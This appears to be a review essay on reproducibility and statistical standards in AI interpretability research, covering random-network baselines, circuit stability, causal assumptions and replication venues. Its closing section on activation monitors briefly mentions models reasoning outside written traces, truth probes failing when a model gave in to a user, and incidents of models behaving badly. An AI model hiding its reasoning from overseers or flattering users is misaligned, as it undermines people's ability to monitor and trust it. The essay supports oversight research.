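*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, posted by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues in December 2025, argues that interpretability has a similar problem. A "dead salmon" occurs when a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, usually a network with random weights. The paper collects examples from across the field. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a prediction, can look just as plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Probes, SAEs and circuit searches have also found apparent structure in random networks. So has causal abstraction, which tests whether a network's internal states match the steps of a proposed algorithm.

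The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error. They would then report the uncertainty and test the explanation against a stated alternative, such as a random network:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks tested)

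If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues ran this test on three kinds of probe, using 100 randomised networks for each. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. For the locations of places, they kept Pythia-160M's trained word embeddings and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, so much of the information about location was present before the first layer. The trained layers raised this figure slightly, while random layers reduced it to about 38% by the end.

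The film-review result needs some caution because it came from only 1,000 sentences, and the later layers showed a clear upward trend compared with the random networks. As with small brain studies, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there is no difference. The paper also warns against concluding that a layer contains no information about parts of speech just because random networks perform equally well.

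The salmon's "activity" was noise, so correcting for multiple comparisons removed it. With random networks, researchers need a better comparison, and a stricter threshold won't help. Random weights preserve real information about the input, so a larger sample would only make the probe's success more significant.

The paper addresses the objection that better methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework. It argues that many improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers adopted one method at a time. This is a fair point, but it supports using such controls more than it supports the formal framework. The paper calls the framework tentative and exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

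### How far the comparison goes

Interpretability researchers have some large advantages over brain-imaging researchers. An hour of MRI costs about $1,000, and the scanner records a slow, noisy trace of nerve activity. A researcher with an open model can copy it, read every activation, and run it on a million inputs. Reruns are exact, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Eklund and colleagues needed data with no real effect, so they had to rely on scans of resting people, whose breathing and heartbeat interfered with the data. An interpretability researcher can instead randomise a whole network or just one layer.

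Researchers can also intervene on any part of a network. The Dead Salmons paper gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If a researcher sets B to 0, A alone still gives the right output for every input, and vice versa. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B therefore both look perfect, and they are the same size, so choosing the smaller one doesn't help. But if the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output changes to 1, which the B-only circuit doesn't predict. The same test on B rules out the A-only circuit, so the correct circuit must include both components. In a large network, however, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between rival explanations.

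The sample-size problem is different in interpretability. Studying one network on thousands of inputs is like studying one person intensively, and more inputs can't make up for a lack of retrained networks. For example, if someone used the nine *PolyPythias* runs of one size to test whether models with more stable heads also make better predictions, the correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level.

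Even when researchers study an exact copy of a network, they still have to choose how to analyse it. The seven circuit studies that Miller and colleagues compared all made different choices about ablation, much as the 70 teams all analysed their scans differently. Circuit searches also use cut-offs, so the lesson from the 70 teams is to publish the score of every connection as well as the list of those that passed. Others can then see whether two circuits really disagree or whether similar scores fell on different sides of a cut-off.

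Bennett and colleagues distinguished multiple comparisons from another error, in which researchers select voxels because they correlate strongly with some measure and then report the correlation from the same data. The reported correlation is too high because this selection favours voxels whose correlations were raised by chance. The same bias arises if someone picks the attention heads with the largest patching effects and then reports those effects from the same prompts. Measuring the effects on new prompts would fix this, and new prompts are easy to produce.

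Brain imaging also has a problem called *reverse inference*, which means concluding that a person is using a particular mental process because a certain region is active. This fails when the region is involved in several processes. Labelling a feature from the inputs that activate it carries the same risk. For example, the "coffee" feature fired on "coffin".

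## Standards of evidence for interpretability claims

Brain-imaging researchers now have standard corrections for their most common statistical errors, and software that applies them. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on an equivalent, but several groups have proposed rules, and some conferences now have separate tracks for replications.

### Stability figures for circuits

Méloux and colleagues want researchers who publish a circuit to report how much it changes when the data change. Researchers would repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples, then report the average overlap between pairs of circuits and the variation in the circuits' error rate. If the average overlap did not exceed the team's tentative threshold of 0.8, researchers would warn readers that the list of edges may be unreliable.

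That minimum is stricter than it looks, because two circuits of the same size must share about 89% of their edges to reach it. The team reported bootstrap results for eight combinations of model and task, and only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small met the minimum.

A stable circuit can also be wrong. The team suggests reporting the error rate's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean), but this is zero for a circuit whose output differs from the model's on 75% of examples every time. Researchers therefore need to publish the error rate as well.

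Méloux and colleagues also ask researchers to justify their settings and try others. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 28 edges and another gave one with 10. The two circuits shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet their outputs differed from the model's at similar rates, on 19% and 20% of examples. A researcher who had tried only one combination would have had no reason to suspect that another would give such a different circuit with a similar error rate.

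The strength of the intervention also matters. A researcher can add random noise to the input instead of patching in activations from an altered sentence. The circuit that researchers identified this way in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise, so they recommend testing a range of levels.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu point out that a score can be reproducible without showing what caused the behaviour. More stable results would not solve this problem. They borrow their remedy from economics, where researchers who claim that a policy caused a change are expected to state the assumptions under which their data would show this.

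Lin and Liu list two assumptions for activation patching besides the one about dormant pathways: that the circuit includes every pathway that matters, and that the score measures the behaviour in question. One assumption for SAEs is that the dictionary matches the model's own features and isn't one of many equally good dictionaries.

In an example from a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues, patching what seemed to be the right direction for a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected. But activating a direction at right angles to it, in the same small subspace, produced the same change. The original effect was real and repeatable, but it couldn't show that the model relied on that particular direction.

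Under Lin and Liu's protocol, a paper's abstract would state whether a claim is causal and what kind of evidence supports it. The main text would list the assumptions behind the claim. For each one, it would give either a test or a result that would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed.

To show that researchers rarely do this, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, including Wang and colleagues' circuit study and Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. One person coded each paper on four questions.

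| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | Explicitly in 2, implicitly in 8; none gave a basis for identifying the cause |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | None had a section for them; 6 discussed them partly, 4 not at all |
| Do the researchers test an assumption? | 3 did a partial sensitivity analysis, 7 did nothing |
| Do they use a validation score as causal support without separately stating assumptions? | Yes in 5, partly in 3, no in 2 |

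The two papers that avoided the last problem, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were both about how validation can fail.

Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so these numbers don't estimate rates for the field. At least one of their classifications also seems harsh. They record no test of assumptions for Wang and colleagues, who had searched for sets of attention heads that would show their circuit was incomplete, found some, and reported the failure. That search tested whether the circuit includes every pathway that matters, which is one of the assumptions Lin and Liu list.

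Lin and Liu's follow-up with 30 papers is weaker than its size suggests. Two people coded the papers using only titles, abstracts and basic details. Neither recorded a section on assumptions in any paper, but an abstract can't show whether the main text has one. The coders agreed 57% of the time on how far the papers disclosed their assumptions, which is 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements, either 19 or 26 papers relied on a validation score in place of assumptions. They argue that the low agreement supports their case because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise, but vague coding rules would produce the same disagreement. The proposal is sensible even if the audit is a poor measure of how much researchers need it.

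Barez and colleagues suggest measurements that could test some of these assumptions. Besides using random ablations as a control, researchers would check whether the circuit matters for the target behaviour in particular:

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours

Suppose ablating some heads lowers the score for addition by 3 points and the scores for subtraction and spelling by 0.5 each. The specificity is 3/(3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.75. With ten control behaviours that each fall by 0.5, the specificity of the same heads would be 3/(3 + 10 × 0.5), or about 0.38. A specificity score therefore means little unless researchers also report which controls they used. Ideally, they would choose the controls before seeing the results.

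### Review that continues after publication

Reviewers usually read a paper once, before publication, but many of the most useful checks come later. Lan and colleagues give the example of a researcher who retested the circuit for the Mary sentence with another method, causal scrubbing, and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. The result appeared in a comment on the forum LessWrong, so people who read only the original paper would not see it.

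Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, criticisms, negative results and half-finished experiments. Researchers would use this evidence to debate guidelines, which would stay open to revision. Software would also record what each claim depends on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the system would downgrade every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims.

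They also describe an imaginary audit of a medical model that labels patients' descriptions of their symptoms as urgent or not. The auditors check the data, repeat the patching experiment with new seeds, and get similar plots. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of "urgent". Suppose a patch changes the probabilities like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Urgent" | 0.20 | 0.30 |
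| "Non-urgent" | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but it is still twice the probability of "non-urgent", so the logit difference hasn't changed. The patched component made both answers more likely and had no effect on the choice between them. In the imaginary audit, several components that had looked important have only this effect, and the auditors reject the study's main claim even though its results reproduced.

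The platform is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on users they have not yet recruited. Researchers currently get little credit for checking other people's work. The team hopes that public profiles listing each person's reviews and replications would help, much as public code helps programmers apply for jobs. That seems plausible, but only if employers start to value the profiles.

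### Where researchers can publish replications

Some venues already offer publication, a more conventional reward. In BlackboxNLP's 2026 reproducibility challenge, entrants could strengthen a paper's baselines, remove parts of a method to see which ones produce the result, try the method on other models or tasks, or improve how the original study measured success. The organisers explicitly welcomed negative results.

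In its call for papers, BlackboxNLP also announced a special track for replication papers of up to six pages, and encouraged authors to include controls, report effect sizes and test generalisation. Short papers suit this work because a careful retest of one result may not fill a normal paper. None of the four themes explicitly covers retraining a model with new seeds, perhaps because few authors could afford it.

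NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, made the existing Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track for its December 2026 meeting. NeurIPS invites confirmations of earlier findings as well as failures to reproduce them. A venue that published only failures would make the field look less reliable than it is. Papers must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

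The track covers all of machine learning, but only claims published in leading conferences and journals since 2025. It therefore excludes some of the findings that interpretability researchers rely on most, including the 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small and probably the rhyme-planning result in Haiku, which Anthropic published on its own website.

Second Look Research, a small organisation that replicates AI safety papers, has its summer fellows get the original experiments working and plans to rerun them when companies release new models. It expects most of these reruns to cost no more than $5,000, since the fellows will already have dealt with incomplete code and settings that differ from the published ones. The results it has highlighted concern how models reason in writing and how much they can reason without it, rather than circuits or features. Rerunning experiments on circuits or features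 would be harder, because outsiders can prompt a closed model but can't read its activations.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

The proposals above differ mostly in emphasis, and they can be combined if the evidence required depends on how broad a claim is. The following standard is a synthesis, and none of the papers proposes it in this form.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This component matters in this model | A rerun, resampled data, controls and a reimplementation; also new method seeds if a trained tool such as an SAE found the component |
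| Models of this kind do this | All of the above, plus new model seeds |
| Language models do this | All of the above, plus transfer to models with other designs, sizes and training data |

Even the narrowest claim needs a reimplementation, because rerunning the original code can reproduce its errors. For example, anyone who reran the code for Jacopin's first paper on rhyme planning would have found the same false features.

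The controls should match the claim. If researchers say that five heads matter, they should compare those heads with many random sets of five from similar layers. If they also say that the heads carry a particular piece of information, they need a test that keeps that information the same and changes everything else. Quirke's supposed addition head failed this kind of test after passing several others. Researchers should also state the assumptions behind a causal claim, as Lin and Liu propose.

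For a claim about models of a certain kind, the number of retrained copies limits how strong the wording can be. If a share p of all such models have the mechanism, the probability that n independently trained models all have it is pⁿ. The smallest share that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Retrained models, all with the mechanism | Smallest plausible share of such models |
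|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 25 | 89% |

Finding a mechanism in all five models tested is good evidence that it is common in such models, but not that nearly all of them have it. Researchers also have to say in advance what should reappear, such as an attention head's function and rough depth in the network.

Claims about language models in general are the hardest to support, since nobody can draw a random sample of all language models. Testing ten models from one company is less useful than testing a few from different companies, because models from one company probably share much of their design and training data. Maar and colleagues successfully steered the last word of a line in every model they tested, so their results support a fairly general claim about that kind of steering, but not a similar claim about line breaks.

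Under this standard, researchers could still publish a finding that has passed none of these retests, as long as they present it as a hypothesis rather than an established result. Most of the field's ideas began this way.

### A specimen report

Most of this evidence would fit on one page. The report below concerns an imaginary network, Model M, with 12 attention heads in each layer. It completes sentences such as "The lamp cost 300 kroner and the chair cost 500" with the right currency. **All the numbers are invented.**

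| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Head 2 in layer 7 and head 5 in layer 8 carry the currency to the last token of the sentence. The claim is causal and applies only to Model M. |
| Main assumption | Patching these heads does not activate a pathway that is normally inactive. |
| Main result | Patching both heads from a sentence about pounds lowers the logit difference between "kroner" and "pounds" from 3.2 to 0.8, a drop of 2.4. |
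| Rerun on another machine | Drop of 2.4 |
| 100 bootstrap samples | Drop of 2.1 to 2.7 in 95 of them; the search chose both heads in 93 |
| New sentences, not used to choose the heads | Drop of 2.3 |
| Random heads | All 121 pairs from the same two layers that include neither head: average drop 0.1, largest 0.7 |
| Patch from a sentence with the same currency but different objects | Drop of 0.1 |
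| Reimplementation by a second team | Drop of 2.2 |
| Five retrained copies | One or two heads carry the currency in 3 copies; the other 2 need at least four heads |
| Other models | Not tested |
| Known failure | Drop of only 0.6 when the sentence mentions two currencies |

These results support the claim about Model M for sentences with a single currency. The patch that kept the currency the same had almost no effect, so the heads aren't just carrying general information about the sentence. None of the 121 random pairs came close to the chosen pair, and the formula from the Dead Salmons paper gives p = 1/122, or about 0.008.

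The results don't show that models trained this way use one or two heads for the task, because two of the five copies needed more than two. The researchers could say that some retrained copies do. The last two rows are as useful as the others because a second team can use them to decide where to look next.

### Cost, closed models and early rules

Resampling often takes less computation than it seems. Many circuit searches score every edge separately on every sentence, so a team can save those scores and draw its bootstrap samples from them. For each sample, it then only has to average the scores and select the edges again, without rerunning the network. This doesn't work for searches like ACDC, where each decision to remove an edge affects the next one.

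Retraining is much more expensive, and no outside team could afford to retrain the largest models. The graded standard doesn't require retraining for a claim about a single model. A team that can't afford new model seeds can still study one model well, but it has to limit its claim to that model rather than to language models in general. Barez and colleagues also warn that applying all five parts of their own evaluation framework could be too expensive in large studies, especially the experiments with human participants.

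Findings about closed models are harder to reproduce because outsiders can't rerun experiments like those on Haiku. Anthropic could still publish the details missing from its paper and let an outside team run the experiments on the company's computers. Until a company does something like this, readers should treat its findings about closed models as not independently reproduced, however careful the original work was.

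Some researchers may also think it's too early to set rules in such a young field. If reviewers required a fixed threshold, such as an overlap above 0.8, researchers would have a reason to favour search methods that return the same circuit every time, even if it is the wrong one. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal, backed by evidence, and easy to drop. Lin and Liu point out that stating assumptions doesn't commit anyone to a particular method. Both replies are reasonable, and they support asking researchers to report their results under each retest, but not rejecting papers that miss a particular threshold.

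### Checklists and box-ticking

Even good rules can become a formality, and language researchers have some evidence of this from their own conferences. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined the checklists for 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a major language-processing conference. Authors answered 23 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and were supposed to explain most "no" answers.

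In the main track, about 45% of those explanations were empty or no more than ten words long. In 15.5% of the papers, the authors answered "no" to a general question but "yes" to one that depended on it, for example by saying that they had used no data, code or models and then that they had documented them. (The abstract gives 6% for contradictions, but the detailed count is 281 of 1,809 papers.)

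Word count is a crude measure of quality. Jinnath and Zhao's appendix gives "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation, but at eight words it would count as too brief. The contradictions are better evidence of carelessness, though confusing questions could have caused some of them. Authors answered the questions about reproducibility more fully than those about ethics and risks, which is mildly encouraging for interpretability.

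Incentives may explain some of the problem. Jinnath and Zhao cite a study by Magnusson and colleagues, which found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Some authors had given the same answer to every question.

They mostly suggest changing the form, such as by disabling questions that no longer apply and refusing empty explanations. For interpretability, a better remedy would be to ask for results instead of a "yes". An author can tick a box that says "We tested random controls" after trying a single random set of heads. A table that gives the number of sets, their average effect and the largest effect would make a weak control harder to hide. Authors could still choose flattering numbers, but others could check them against the code.

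### What a monitor needs

Interpretability researchers increasingly want tools that work now, even if they can't fully explain the network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on explaining whole networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

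Lindsey says newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. If such a monitor gives accurate warnings, it may not matter whether anyone can reproduce the mechanism behind them. Two probes trained with different seeds could use different directions and still flag the same conversations.

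In that case, researchers need to reproduce the warnings. A second team should find similar rates of missed cases and false alarms on new data, and the developer should measure them again whenever it changes the model. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of those but flags 1% of harmless actions. In a million actions, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

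Rare behaviour also makes it hard to show that a monitor works at all. If it catches all 20 known cases, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%,

and that assumes that future cases will resemble the known ones. Ying and colleagues' truth probes, for example, failed when a model gave in to a user. Knowing what a probe detects, and whether the model uses it, can help researchers predict failures like this before they happen. Evidence about mechanisms is therefore most valuable when there are few real cases to test on.

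Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents in which its models behaved badly. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the situation influenced it. Investigators can't answer those questions from accurate warnings. An explanation of why a model took a particular action is a causal claim about one network, so it needs controls, stated assumptions and a second implementation. It doesn't need new model seeds, because it isn't a claim about what a retrained model would have done.

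According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Developers can reasonably use a monitor whose mechanism they don't fully understand as long as other safeguards are in place. If they rely on it alone, they will need much better evidence of when it fails.
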